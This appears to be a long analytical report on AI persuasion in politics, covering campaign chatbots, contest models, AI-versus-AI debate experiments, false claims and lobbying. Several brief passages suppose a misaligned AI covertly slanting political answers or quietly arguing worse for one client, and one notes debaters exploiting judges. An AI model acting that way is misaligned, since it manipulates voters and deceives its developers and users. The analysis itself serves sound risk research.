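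If every conversation moved a voter by 12.9 points, reaching 15% of voters would produce almost exactly a 2-point average shift. But that figure comes from experiments in which researchers told an AI to argue for one side. A chatbot that describes both candidates and links to voter guides should have a much smaller effect in any one direction. If a slight slant in its answers moved the people it reached by 3 points, the average shift across all voters would be 0.45 points at the same 15% reach.

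Campaigns can't instruct these chatbots, so they try to influence what the chatbots learn and cite. Run for Something, a left-wing group, has built a tool that tracks what AI models say about candidates and recommends ways to change it. "We're campaigning for the AI vote now," said Eric Wilson, who runs a conservative group that does similar research. One study found that chatbots presented the Republican economic message more coherently than the Democratic one, according to NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems*. The researchers think models reproduce a message more coherently when a party repeats it consistently across its own material, official records and the news.

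The company that trains a chatbot has far more control over its answers than any campaign does. A misaligned AI that ran a popular assistant would have a similar advantage, since it would already be talking to the voters that campaigns struggle to reach. But it would have to favour one side across millions of conversations without users, journalists or its developer noticing a pattern. If people came to see it as partisan, DiGiuseppe and Robison's results suggest that it would become less persuasive and that some users would stop asking it political questions.

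## When both sides have persuasive AI, do their efforts cancel out?

A campaign that finds an audience still has opponents, who can use persuasive AI too. Whether two equally good persuaders cancel each other out depends on how their effects combine, who hears them and how the decision is made. This question is about the relative strength of the two sides, and is separate from whether being right gives one side an advantage.

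### Adding up two campaigns

Suppose side A reaches 30% of an audience and side B reaches 20%, and each shifts the people it reaches by 10 points in its own direction. If the effects add up, A moves the average by 3 points and B moves it back by 2, so A gains 1 point. If A then gets a better AI that shifts people by 13 points, its net gain rises to 1.9 points. B would have to reach 39% of the audience to cancel A's effect.

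Now suppose no persuader can exceed a ceiling of 10 points. A was already at the ceiling, so its better AI adds nothing and its net gain is 1 point again. With both sides at the ceiling, the net gain is 10 points times the difference in reach, so neither side can improve its position by arguing better, only by reaching more people, which takes money or access.

Without the ceiling, both sides might get the 13-point AI. A's net gain would then be 1.3 points, up from 1 point when both had the weaker AI. In this additive model, equal improvements help the side that reaches more people, and cancel out only if both sides reach the same number.

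The two sides' effects can also cancel on average without cancelling for each person, because many people may hear from only one side. Suppose A reaches 30% of the audience and B reaches 20%, and hearing from A doesn't change a person's chance of hearing from B. Then 24% hear only A, 14% hear only B and 6% hear both. Under the same assumption, if each side's chatbot got the 1.7% response rate that one midterm campaign got from its texts, about 3 voters in 10,000 would talk to both.

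Votes depend on whose opinions change. If side A wins over people who were just short of supporting its bill, and side B weakens support by the same amount among equally many people who still favour the bill afterwards, average support stays the same but A gains votes.

### From effort to the chance of winning

Economists use contest functions to calculate each side's chance of winning from both sides' efforts. The best known comes from Gordon Tullock, who studied lobbying. In its simplest form, a side's chance of winning is its own effort divided by the total effort. A side can double its effort by spending twice as much or by getting twice as much persuasion for its money. If A's effort is 30 and B's is 20, A has a 60% chance of winning. If AI makes both sides ten times as effective, their efforts become 300 and 200, and A's chance is still 60%.

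The odds may stay the same while both sides work much harder. Take two evenly matched groups fighting over a law worth 100 to each of them. If each spent 5, each would have a 50% chance of winning. But either could raise its chance to about 77% by spending 17 instead, gaining about 27 in expected value for an extra 12 in spending. The only stable outcome is for each to spend 25, which leaves the odds at 50%. If AI halves the price of a message, each side still spends 25 but produces twice as many messages.

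*Two-Stage Asymmetric Tullock Contests with Cost Shifters and Endogenous Continuation Decision* (2025) solves the case of rivals with unequal tools, assuming that each extra unit of effort costs more than the last. The odds depend only on ratios between the two sides, so changes that help both equally still cancel out. But in an otherwise even contest, halving one side's costs raises its chance of winning to 59%, and doubling its effectiveness raises it to 67%.

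Tullock's full formula has an exponent, $m$, which sets how much a lead is worth:

$$P_A = \frac{e_A^m}{e_A^m + e_B^m}$$

Here $e_A$ and $e_B$ are A's and B's efforts. The middle column below gives A's chance of winning if its effort is 30% greater than B's. The last column is for a different case, in which the sides are evenly matched and choose how much to spend. Its values follow from a formula in *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021).

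| Exponent | Chance of winning with 30% more effort | Share of the prize that two equal rivals spend in total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 53% | 25% |
| 1 | 57% | 50% |
| 2 | 63% | 100% |
| 10 | 93% | 100% |

A high exponent makes a small lead in persuasion valuable, which gives both sides a reason to spend more. The exponent is very high when an official always backs the slightly stronger case. It is lower in elections, where scandals, recessions and other chance events often outweigh a small lead. Cheap AI could also raise total spending by bringing in more contestants. Under the same formula with an exponent of one, two equal rivals together spend 50% of the prize's value, while ten spend 90%.

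### When equal improvements help the leader

Tullock's formula assumes that only the ratio of efforts matters. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, proposed an alternative in which the difference matters:

$$P_A = \frac{1}{1 + \exp[k(e_B - e_A)]}$$

The constant $k$ sets how much each unit of difference in effort affects the odds. With $k = 0.04$, a value from Hirshleifer's examples, efforts of 30 and 20 again give A a 60% chance. But if both sides double their efforts, A's chance rises to 69%, because its lead grows from 10 to 20. So whether equal improvements cancel out depends partly on which formula fits the contest.

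The two formulas also differ when one side makes no effort. Under Tullock's, that side always loses to one that makes any effort. This is implausible in politics, since a legislator may reject a bill that nobody lobbied against. Under Hirshleifer's, B would still have a 23% chance of winning if it made no effort while A's effort was 30. Both sides may make no effort if the stakes are low enough. If A values the prize at 400 and B at 100, A's effort is about 66 and B makes none, which leaves B a 7% chance of winning.

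Skaperdas and Vaidya, in *Contested Persuasion*, derive both the ratio formula and a difference formula from how a voter, legislator or agency head might weigh evidence. The ratio formula applies when more resources reliably produce stronger evidence. The difference formula applies when more resources only raise the chance of finding a favourable piece of evidence. The ratio formula probably fits AI when it is writing arguments, and the difference formula when it is searching for a study that supports its side.

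Hackenburg and colleagues' study of expert persuaders offers some support for the ratio formula, because it found that persuasion rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of claims. If two rivals with the same audience both tripled their number of claims, each would gain the same number of points, and the gap between them would not change. But the study didn't test rivals competing for the same person, and someone faced with two long lists of claims might stop reading.

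For a decision-maker who weighs evidence by ratio, Skaperdas and Vaidya's result has a simple form:

$$\text{odds for A} = \text{prior odds} \times \text{bias} \times \left(\frac{E_A}{E_B}\right)^m$$

$E_A$ and $E_B$ are the strength of each side's evidence, and "bias" is how much more weight the decision-maker gives to A's evidence than to B's. If the evidence is equally strong, the odds depend only on her prior and her bias. An unbiased official who starts four to one against A would side with A 20% of the time. To get even odds with her, A would need evidence four times as strong as B's if the exponent is one, or twice as strong if it is two. When the two sides' efforts cancel out, the advantage goes to whichever side the decision-maker already preferred, often the defenders of existing policy.

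Skaperdas and Vaidya assume that the decision-maker doesn't consider how each side produced its evidence. A more suspicious official would discount a large amount of evidence from a rich lobby, so extra resources would help less.

A stronger persuader can also affect policy by changing what its opponent proposes. In Skaperdas and Vaidya's account of lobbying, each group chooses what to propose and then how much to spend. Evenly matched groups propose the policy they most want, but a group that is far behind in organisation or faces a hostile official moderates its proposal to improve its chances. So if one side gets a much better AI, its opponent may propose less, and the law may end up closer to what that side wants even if the opponent wins.

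### Unequal access to AI

Hackenburg and colleagues warn that campaigns and lobbying firms with the most capable AI could beat rivals who have better arguments or more talented advocates. The advantage should be largest when the other side has no AI. AI was 5.9 points more persuasive than professional canvassers, so if each side reached 30% of an audience, the side with AI would gain about 1.8 points.

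The gap between two AI models is probably smaller. A rich campaign can pay for the best proprietary model, while a poor one may have to use an open model, which anyone can download and run. All six models in the expert study were proprietary, so it can't show how far behind an open model would be, but experiments from 2025 allow a rough guess. *The levers* found that ten times as much computing power in training added 1.6 points and that a newer version of GPT-4o added 3.5. If both sides reached 30% of an audience, a side whose model lagged by 1.6 or 3.5 points would lose 0.5 or 1.1 points, respectively. AI's lead over expert humans also seems to come largely from producing many claims quickly, which open models can do too. A model that is well behind in mathematics or programming may therefore be only slightly behind in persuasion.

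Data could become a bigger source of inequality than the models. Hackenburg and colleagues published only 24 example transcripts from the expert study. They kept the rest private partly because transcripts labelled with their effects could help someone train a more persuasive AI. Unlike a local campaign group, a company with millions of its own conversations could make such a dataset.

Cheap AI could also narrow the gap between richer and poorer campaigners. Canvassers in the expert study earned £140 an hour, which few small charities could afford, and Hackenburg and colleagues think widely available AI could help such groups compete with richer rivals. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, in *Import AI 462*, treats access to persuasive AI as a choice for society. If the market alone decides who gets it, he expects advertising and marketing to become far more effective, perhaps with harmful side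 effects. If only governments have it, he thinks power could become concentrated in them, which would be especially dangerous under authoritarian regimes. Nobody outside government would then have comparable AI to respond with.

### Timing and one-sided audiences

Persuasion fades, so the side that speaks last can have an advantage. Suppose A talks to voters a month before a referendum, B talks to the same voters the day before, and each conversation shifts them 10 points toward the speaker's side. Only about 40% of an effect may remain after a month. In that case, A's shift would shrink to 4 points by polling day while B's would still be 10, giving B a net gain of 6 points even though the two are equally persuasive.

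Speaking first is an advantage when the decision comes before the other side can answer. An official might approve an exemption before the people it harms have heard of it. AI could help opponents answer sooner by drafting a reply in seconds, but only if they know that a decision is coming.

Skaperdas and Vaidya describe a 1986 model by Roger Congleton in which every message is certain to reach the audience. Either side can then defeat any campaign by changing its own message or repeating it more often, so there is no stable outcome. This suggests that whoever can respond last has a large advantage.

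In practice, many messages never reach their audience. Hackenburg and colleagues note that websites and messaging services use identity checks that could keep AI persuaders out, and they expect such barriers to grow. If the barriers block only one side's AI, part of the audience will hear only the other side's case. An official in a private meeting, or a voter consulting a chatbot alone, also hears only one case.

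### Suppliers that serve both sides

Two campaigns with equal access to the same AI may still not get equal help from it. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that the companies that build and control the models could favor one side by deciding which positions the models will argue for. That would shift power to those companies.

If an AI refused outright to work for one side, that side would notice and could look for another supplier. A small handicap would be harder to detect. Suppose a model shifts listeners by 13 points when it works for side A and by 12 when it works for side B. If both sides reach 30% of the audience, A gains 0.3 points. B would have to run a very large experiment to detect the one-point difference in persuasiveness. In the expert study, the comparison between the restricted AI and the coached debaters used more than 1,000 conversations for each, and still had a margin of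 error of about 1.7 points.

Differences can also arise without anyone intending them. Waldron reports that in the experiments during the American, Canadian and Polish elections, chatbots that supported right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries than those that supported left-leaning ones. This shows that one model can argue differently for two sides, though not that the inaccuracies made the right-leaning chatbots less persuasive.

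A misaligned AI that worked for both sides would be in an unusually strong position, because it could influence the outcome without being more persuasive than a rival. It could let most of the two campaigns' efforts cancel out and argue slightly less well for the side it wanted to lose. Using AIs from different suppliers would protect the two sides, unless those AIs had the same hidden aim.

### Leaders who take turns

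Contest functions describe a single decision, but parties and governments persuade the same public for decades. *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) models leaders who need a majority to enact one of two policies. Which policy a leader wants depends on circumstances that change randomly between periods. Leaders can shift public opinion at a cost, which rises disproportionately with the size of the shift. Polarisation in this model means only how close the public is to an even split, not how hostile the two sides are to each other.

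A single leader never moves the public away from an even split, and often moves it closer. In an invented example, the right policy is worth 100 to the leader, and shifting public support by $x$ points costs $x^2$. Support for the current policy is 58%, and there is a 50% chance that the leader will want the opposite policy next time. If the leader does nothing now, bringing support down to 50% later would cost 64, or 32 on average. If the leader lowers support to 55% now, at a cost of 9, the policy keeps its majority and the average future cost falls to 12.5. The total is then 21.5 on average, so the leader expects to spend less by moving the public closer to an even split now. As persuasion gets cheaper, a single leader moves the public toward an even split faster.

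The calculation changes when Kunievsky adds a rival leader. The two take turns in power and always want opposite policies. With support at 55%, the rival could reverse the majority at a cost of only 25. If the first leader raises support to 60%, reversing it costs 100, which is as much as the policy is worth, so the rival leaves it alone. Kunievsky calls such a position a "semi-lock". Raising support costs the first leader 25 and brings an average benefit of 50, since there is a 50% chance of still wanting the policy next time. Here rivalry makes the public less polarised, because each leader wants a majority that is too costly for the other to overturn.

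Cheaper persuasion can increase or reduce polarisation. If AI cuts both leaders' costs to a quarter of their original level, the rival can afford a shift of 20 points, so a majority has to be 70% to be safe. A leader who starts at 60% will find it worth paying to reach 70%, which makes the public less divided. But if costs fall below a twenty-fifth, the rival can afford to overturn even a unanimous public. In Kunievsky's long-run simulations, very cheap persuasion moves the public to an even split, because neither leader can stop the other and a divided public is the easiest to move.

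In that case, the two leaders' efforts don't cancel out. Each leader gets the policy they want while in power, and the next leader can reverse it. This result depends partly on the model's assumption that only the leader in power can shift opinion. The model leaves out the possibility that an opposition with its own AI could resist while the other leader is in power.

The model also sets no ceiling on persuasion, so a leader who spends enough can win over everyone. A ceiling would make safe majorities possible again. If no leader could shift support by more than 15 points in one turn, a 66% majority would survive the next leader's turn no matter how cheap persuasion became.

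### What experiments have tested

No published experiment seems to measure how people's political opinions change when they talk to opposing AI persuaders, although a small one may have been missed. The large experiments gave each participant only one side of an issue. In *The levers*, the AI argued for a single assigned position. In the first experiment of Chen and colleagues' 2026 paper, some participants talked to a chatbot that argued either for immigration or against the minimum wage, and no chatbot argued the other side. Participants in the expert study could return for more conversations, but within each part of the study they had to discuss a different issue each time.

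The election experiments come closest to testing this, because some people talked to a chatbot that supported one candidate and others to a chatbot that supported the opponent. According to Waldron, the researchers chose the direction at random so that the experiments wouldn't shift opinion overall. But balanced effects across two groups don't show that the effects would cancel out in one person who heard both sides. If half the participants move 10 points toward one candidate and half move 10 points toward the other, the average stays the same even though everyone's opinion has shifted.

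Subtracting one published effect from another also doesn't give the net effect of hearing both sides. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 2.4 points more than the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters, but that compares two separate groups, so it can't predict what a likely Trump voter would think after talking to both chatbots.

A proper test would randomly assign people to hear side A, side B, both or neither. If A alone moved people 13 points one way and B alone moved them 10 points the other way, adding the effects would predict a 3-point shift toward A among those who heard both. A different result would show that the conversations interact. For example, the first might make people resistant to the second, or the second might replace what they remembered of the first. The researchers would also need to vary the order of the conversations and the delay between them,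 because the side that spoke last might have the larger effect even with the weaker AI.

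## When both sides are heard, does the better case win?

Two equally skilled persuaders can have very unequal cases, because one of them may be right. If being right helps enough, an opponent could beat even a brilliant AI that argues for something false. On a factual question, such as whether a pesticide kills bees, the better case is the one with the true conclusion. Questions of values, such as how much a city should pay to keep a park, may have no true answer, so a more modest test is whether people end up on the side that fits their own values.

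### When rivals can prove what they say

Theory is most favourable to the truth when advocates can hide evidence but can't forge it. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that a shrewd decision-maker may not even need a second advocate. Suppose every pesticide maker knows how many bees its product kills and can prove the figure. A regulator who knows this can assume the worst about any maker that stays silent. The maker of the safest pesticide will publish its figure to escape that assumption. The maker of the second safest then publishes for the same reason, and so on down to the worst.

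Scepticism stops working if the regulator doesn't know which figures exist or what the pesticide makers want. A rival can then reveal what a maker hides, provided their interests are sufficiently opposed. An environmental group with the same data would publish every damaging figure the maker hid, so even a regulator who believed whatever she saw would have all the evidence. But if the rival is another maker whose product has the same fault, both may prefer to keep quiet about it, and the regulator needs her scepticism again.

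*Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2017) models several advocates who choose what evidence to create. In the earlier example, the prosecutor's investigation pointed to guilt for all 300 guilty defendants in every 1,000 and for 300 innocent ones. A defence lawyer who can order her own tests would order one that separates these two groups, which cuts convictions from 600 to 300. If she tried to keep the evidence vague so that some guilty clients went free, the prosecutor could order a test that exposed them. The judge therefore learns who is guilty, even though neither advocate was trying to inform the judge.

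The result depends on what each advocate can add. If either side can always make the evidence more informative, whatever the other side does, competition never gives the judge less information than collusion would. Without that condition, Gentzkow and Kamenica find that competition can raise or lower the amount of information. For example, a defence lawyer who can't afford the test can't act as a check on the prosecutor. Similarly, if the manufacturer of an unsafe product held all the samples and test data, the product's opponents would struggle against an AI that argued for it.

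### When rivals interpret the same facts

Political opponents often agree on the facts but disagree about what they mean. Schwartzstein and Sunderam model a listener who adopts whichever interpretation makes the known facts most likely, and their result for this kind of dispute is much less encouraging.

Suppose a town council thinks there is a 50% chance that speed cameras will work, and accidents fall after the town installs them. In truth, accidents fall in 80% of towns where cameras work and in 40% of towns where they don't, so the news should raise the council's belief to 67%. An honest advocate explains this. Her opponent replies that traffic was already declining and accidents were bound to fall either way. The fall had a 60% chance under the honest account and a 100% chance under the opponent's. The council adopts the opponent's false account because it fits the fall better, and its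 belief that the cameras work stays at 50%.

A story fits the facts best when it makes them inevitable. But if the facts were inevitable whether or not the cameras work, they carry no information about the cameras, and someone who accepts the story has no reason to change their belief about them. Schwartzstein and Sunderam conclude that competition between persuaders tends to cancel the data's effect on beliefs.

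A rival restrains an advocate with a bad case. In the earlier reactor example, a lone persuader could raise a minister's belief that the reactors were unsafe from 5% to certainty. A rival could bring her back to 5% by saying that some accident was bound to happen sooner or later. But the same reply works just as well if the reactors really are unsafe, so she would also ignore a justified warning.

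Advocates in this model can invent any story they like, and the listener doesn't discount a story for being convenient. Advocates in real disputes have less freedom. For example, if the town's traffic counts show no decline, the opponent of the cameras can't attribute the fall to lighter traffic and needs another explanation.

### Strong and weak arguments in politics

Political scientists have studied competition between frames, which are ways of presenting an issue that emphasise one consideration over others. In 2004 Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault objected that most framing experiments had given people only one side. In their own experiments, people tended to favour more government spending on the poor after hearing that it would help poor people get ahead, and to oppose it after hearing that it would raise taxes. People who heard both frames relied more on their own political values,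 so hearing both sides helped by the modest test for questions of values. The same happened when the question was whether to allow an extremist group to hold a rally, with one frame emphasising free speech and the other public safety.

Dennis Chong and James Druckman (2007) studied what happens when one side has the better frame. They had people rate many frames for effectiveness, then tested combinations of strong and weak ones on other participants. For a proposal to limit urban growth, protecting open space was a strong argument in favour and economic cost a strong argument against, while the claim that voters lacked the competence to decide such matters was a weak argument against. Strong frames beat weak ones even when people heard the weak ones more often, and a weak frame sometimes backfired when set against a strong one.

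So a persuader can't make up for a weak argument by repeating it. An AI therefore couldn't use its speed that way, though it could still produce many different arguments quickly, as it did against the elite debaters. But a frame counts as strong in these experiments if people find it compelling. Chong and Druckman warned that a strong frame need not be a sound argument and may rest on exaggeration or lies. Their results therefore support the view that the more appealing case wins, and an AI might be very good at finding an appealing case for a bad policy.

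Timing also affects which side wins. Chong and Druckman (2010) ran experiments with opposing frames on urban growth and on the Patriot Act, an American surveillance law. The frames tended to cancel out when people saw them together. When days or weeks passed between them, most people gave more weight to the latest one, because the effect of the earlier one had faded. People who thought carefully about the first message tended to stick with it. Either pattern can favour the side with the worse case, depending on when each side speaks.

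### Debates between AIs

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues at OpenAI proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Two equally capable AIs argue for opposite answers to a question, and a less informed judge decides who is right. Irving and colleagues hoped that lying would be harder than exposing a lie, so that an AI trained to win debates would learn to tell the truth. The proposal works only if the better case tends to win even when the judge couldn't have found the answer alone.

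In an early experiment from 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues had AIs debate questions about stories that the judges couldn't read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had neither the story nor a debate. AI judges also became more accurate when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive. But the debaters could quote passages, and the system marked which quotations were genuine, so the judges had something close to the provable evidence that Milgrom and Roberts assumed.

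Two later experiments tested human judges on questions where they often started with the wrong answer. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge whether claims were true, such as a claim that cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite answers and the judge could question both. In others, a single copy argued for one answer, which was wrong about half the time.

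In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used debates about obscure developments in science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. They chose participants so that about half began with a false belief about the general topic. Judges read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with three turns each of at most 100 words. Both studies offered two possible answers, so guessing would be right half the time.

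| Questions and format | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| COVID-19, one adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Obscure science, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Obscure science, one adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Debate helped in both studies, but the better case often lost. Three in ten judges still got the COVID-19 claims wrong, and the judges of obscure science scored less than eight percentage points above the 50% expected from guessing.

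The COVID-19 study also provides rough evidence that an opponent makes a false case much less persuasive. Among judges with mainstream views whose first answer was right, 60.5% switched to the wrong answer when a single adviser argued for it. In debates, where a second AI defended the right answer, only about 13% switched.

The opponent weakened the true case as well. Among mainstream judges who started with the wrong answer, 77.5% changed their minds when a single adviser argued for the right one, but only about 43% did so in debates. A debate thus made judges harder to move in both directions, and it protected correct beliefs more than it protected mistakes. (The single-adviser figures come from 76 and 40 sessions, so they are imprecise.)

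The benefit of debate was less certain for some judges. Rahman and colleagues found that sceptics also gained from a single adviser. Their final accuracy was 4.7 points higher with debate, but that difference could be due to chance. Among all judges who began highly confident in a wrong answer, debate corrected a third and a single adviser corrected 42%, although this difference could also be due to chance. If these results hold up, debate may work least well on people who are confident and wrong, the group a government would most want to correct.

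Carro and colleagues also pooled judges' answers by vote, giving more weight to confident judges, and the pooled accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Having judges discuss the debate with each other did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. Results for AI judges were mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. An agency that used an AI to weigh arguments might therefore lose some of the protection that debate gave human judges.

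Part of debate's lead over a single adviser comes from how the adviser is set up. An adviser that has to argue for a wrong answer half the time is worse than most real advisers, and *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) warns that assigned positions can make this alternative look artificially weak. But an adviser arguing for a false answer is the right comparison when the concern is an AI that wants to mislead. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which many judges went wrong because a lone human adviser had obscured the relevant evidence. In a debate, an opponent can point out that the evidence is being obscured.

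### How voters and officials differ from judges

In both experiments, two copies of the same model argued against each other, so the true and false sides had equally capable advocates. The experiments therefore don't show whether a more capable AI arguing for a false claim could beat a weaker opponent arguing for a true one. No one seems to have tested this with human judges and current models on contested political claims.

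The closest experiment on unequal advocates used debate questions with no right answers. In *This House Debates AI* (Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), Llama 3.1 405B, a model from 2024, faced 20 experienced human debaters in 100 formal debates. Raters scored the AI higher on clarity and confidence but no higher on evidence or how convincing it was, and it won 51.2% of the debates. The raters' own views tended to shift toward whichever side they thought had won. At least for that model, better presentation didn't lead to an advantage in winning. The newer AIs that beat elite debaters in one-sided conversations might have done better.

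*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports some evidence that models are more persuasive when they argue for what they believe, as far as the researchers could measure those beliefs. That would favour the truth if models mostly believe true things. But the judges were also AIs, and a misaligned AI might believe its case and still be wrong about what is good for people.

A judge in these experiments has agreed to pay attention and sees both sides at similar length. A voter may hear only one side, and few would sit through an exchange of eleven minutes, the average session in the COVID-19 study. Voters also have party loyalties and gain very little personally from getting a policy question right. An official has more reason to be careful and can demand documents, but may also have a budget or a career at stake. Many official decisions also require choosing between values, such as cheaper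 food and cleaner rivers, and a good debate can't settle those the way it can settle a claim about masks.

Debaters may also learn to win by exploiting the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) used debate to train models on problems with checkable answers. It found benefits, but it treats exploitation of the judge as the default outcome unless the rules restrict the debaters. It adds that results may differ for value judgements and ambiguous questions. Political campaigns have few such rules. The AIs in the experiments with human judges had no special training to win.

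### Do listeners notice false claims?

Without an opponent to point out false claims, listeners seldom notice them. In the study of expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues checked the claims that humans and AIs made, and asked listeners whether their partner had lied or made things up. Listeners' suspicions were almost unrelated to the actual share of false claims (a correlation of 0.05). Inaccurate claims were about as closely linked to persuasion as accurate ones, and people felt they had learned just as much from them.

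These are correlations, since the researchers didn't randomly assign persuaders to lie. But they suggest that a lone persuader gains little by making a true claim instead of a false one. An advocate with a bad case may have fewer true claims to offer, but can add false ones that work about as well.

In *The levers*, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AIs were often less accurate in the more persuasive settings. Overall, 81% of the AIs' claims were accurate. Telling the newer version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence lowered its accuracy to 62%, from 78% under other instructions. In one of the experiments, the same instruction lowered GPT-4.5's accuracy from 70% to 56%. Picking the most promising of several replies made open models more persuasive and slightly less accurate. The average conversation had 5.6 claims, of which 16%, or about one, were inaccurate. The combinations of features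 with the highest estimated persuasion produced 22.1 claims per conversation, of which 29.7%, or between six and seven, were inaccurate.

The false claims may be a by-product of making so many claims, rather than the reason for the extra persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues told one version of Llama to make up information, and it was no more persuasive than a version given the usual instruction to use facts. But the instruction to fabricate raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so this was a weak test of whether false claims make a model more persuasive.

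### Would a rebuttal repair the damage?

Correcting the false claims might do little by itself. Suppose an opponent refutes every false claim in one of those 22-claim conversations and the listener simply forgets them, leaving about 15 or 16 accurate claims. In the study of expert persuaders, a persuader with three times as many claims was about 4.2 points more persuasive. If the same relationship holds, losing the false claims would reduce the AI's estimated effect of 15.9 points by only about 1.3 points. Most of the effect would come from true claims that all favour one side, and an opponent would need to answer those with its own evidence.

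A rebuttal could do much more if catching the AI in one lie made the listener doubt everything else it had said, or less if the listener lost track of who had refuted what. An AI opponent has the advantage of speed. The elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write a short reply, so a human would need roughly ten minutes to answer six or seven false claims one at a time.

There is no direct evidence on AI rebuttals in political contests. The closest research is about conspiracy theories. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI that supplied facts and counterarguments, without being told to persuade, lowered people's belief in a conspiracy theory by 11.6 points. An ordinary persuasive AI did about equally well, but one that had to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterargument did much worse. Facts can therefore weaken people's false beliefs, at least when nobody in the conversation is defending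 those beliefs.

Thomas Costello and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing a rebuttal. They had GPT-4o argue for or against a conspiracy theory that people were unsure about, and it was about as effective at raising belief as at lowering it. A corrective conversation then reversed the beliefs GPT-4o had created. GPT-4o was also far less able to promote conspiracy theories when told to use only accurate information. These results favour the truth more than the findings on political issues do, perhaps because a false conspiracy theory has few true facts in its favour, whereas most policies have some. But the AI that promoted the theory had no chance to answer the correction, whereas a political rival would.

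An opponent also has to know what it is rebutting. Anyone can watch a campaign's adverts, but a chatbot can tell each voter something different in private. The opponent may then have to warn people about the chatbot in general rather than answer its claims. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), an experiment with 1,500 people, labelling the chatbot as an AI made no detectable difference to persuasion, but disclosing that it intended to persuade them reduced the chatbot's effect by 6.8 points. *Just the Facts* found no clear loss from a similar disclosure, though its margin of error is consistent with a loss of about 6 points.

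A warning of this kind is easy to give and doesn't require access to the conversation. But it doesn't indicate whether the chatbot is right, so it could weaken an honest advocate as much as a dishonest one.

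## How far can persuasion move legislators and regulators?

Officials still have to agree before a law or rule changes, even if the public has been won over. The persuasion experiments tested ordinary adults with little at stake, and officials differ from them in several ways. There are few officials, so a persuader who is refused can't always turn to someone easier to convince. Officials have expert staff who can check claims, and they have lasting interests, such as re-election or an agency's budget, that a good conversation doesn't remove. Organised opponents watch most major proposals and respond to them. The law also limits what officials may do, so a regulator who accepts an argument may still have no power to act on it.

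Officials are easier to persuade than voters in one respect, because listening is part of their job. A lobbyist with an appointment already has access to the official, whereas most campaign chatbots failed because they couldn't reach enough voters.

### Why blocking is easier than passing

A veto point is a person or body whose refusal is enough to stop a proposal. If a proposal has to pass $n$ veto points, and each approves it independently with probability $p$, it passes with probability $p^n$. In the earlier example of five officials who each approve with probability 0.8, that gave about 33%. The chance falls quickly as veto points are added:

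| Chance of each approval | 3 veto points | 5 veto points | 10 veto points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 51% | 33% | 11% |
| 90% | 73% | 59% | 35% |
| 95% | 86% | 77% | 60% |

With five veto points, an AI needs an 87% chance with each official to have an even chance overall, and about a 98% chance with each to have a 90% chance overall. Even a modest limit on persuading each official therefore severely limits the chance of overall approval. If no persuader could raise any official's chance of approving above 90%, a proposal that needed five approvals would have at most a 59% chance.

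A mediocre lobbyist who is good friends with one of the officials could beat a much more persuasive AI, because an opponent doesn't have to match the AI's influence on every official. Suppose the opponent ignores four of the five officials and lowers the fifth one's chance of approving from 80% to 20%. The proposal's chance then falls from 33% to 8%. Even if the AI made the other four certain to approve, the chance would recover only to 20%.

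Existing policy stays in place whenever a proposal fails, so it is easier for an AI to prevent a new law than to pass one. But the default policy varies from field to field. If companies may sell a product until a law restricts it, an AI that wants the product on the market only has to block the law. If the product needs a licence first, as new medicines do, the AI has to get the approvals, and its opponents can block them.

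Proposals are harder to block when officials vote by majority. If the same five officials sit on one committee that needs only three votes, and each still has an 80% chance of approving, the proposal passes 94% of the time. Majority voting increases a persuader's advantage, which a series of separate approvals would reduce. Most laws involve both, since legislators vote by majority in each chamber and the chambers then have to agree.

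Persistence also helps the side that wants change. A proposal with a 33% chance of passing each year has an 86% chance of passing at least once in five years, if the years are independent. Once it passes, it becomes the existing policy, and anyone who wants to repeal it faces the same obstacles. Real attempts aren't independent, though, because an official who refused last year often still has the same reason to refuse. Some laws also expire unless legislators renew them, so a single refusal ends the existing policy instead of protecting it.

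### What lobbying achieves

The record of professional lobbying is consistent with this. In *Lobbying and Policy Change*, Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009) followed 98 issues in Washington for about four years to see who got what they wanted. They chose the issues by asking lobbyists what they had worked on most recently, so the sample includes obscure ones, such as how much a public health programme pays social workers for treating people in nursing homes. Studies of famous lobbying victories leave out the many campaigns that failed.

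Baumgartner and colleagues report that 60% of the lobbying campaigns in their sample failed to change policy. One of the best predictors of a side's success was whether it was defending existing policy. Defenders also needed to do less. Among the sides whose tactics the researchers recorded, 48% of those seeking change drafted legislative language, compared with 23% of defenders, and 22% ran a public relations campaign, compared with 8% of defenders.

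Business groups had more money and more lobbyists than others, but these resources had little relation to outcomes, according to a review of the book for the Cato Institute. They did let groups take part in lobbying, which the poor mostly could not do.

Money may have more influence than this finding suggests, because existing policy is the result of earlier contests, and rich groups may have won many of them. An industry that obtained a tax exemption decades ago only has to keep it, so a study of policy changes will record a period in which nothing happened. The finding is better evidence about new attempts to change policy, where extra resources seem to add little.

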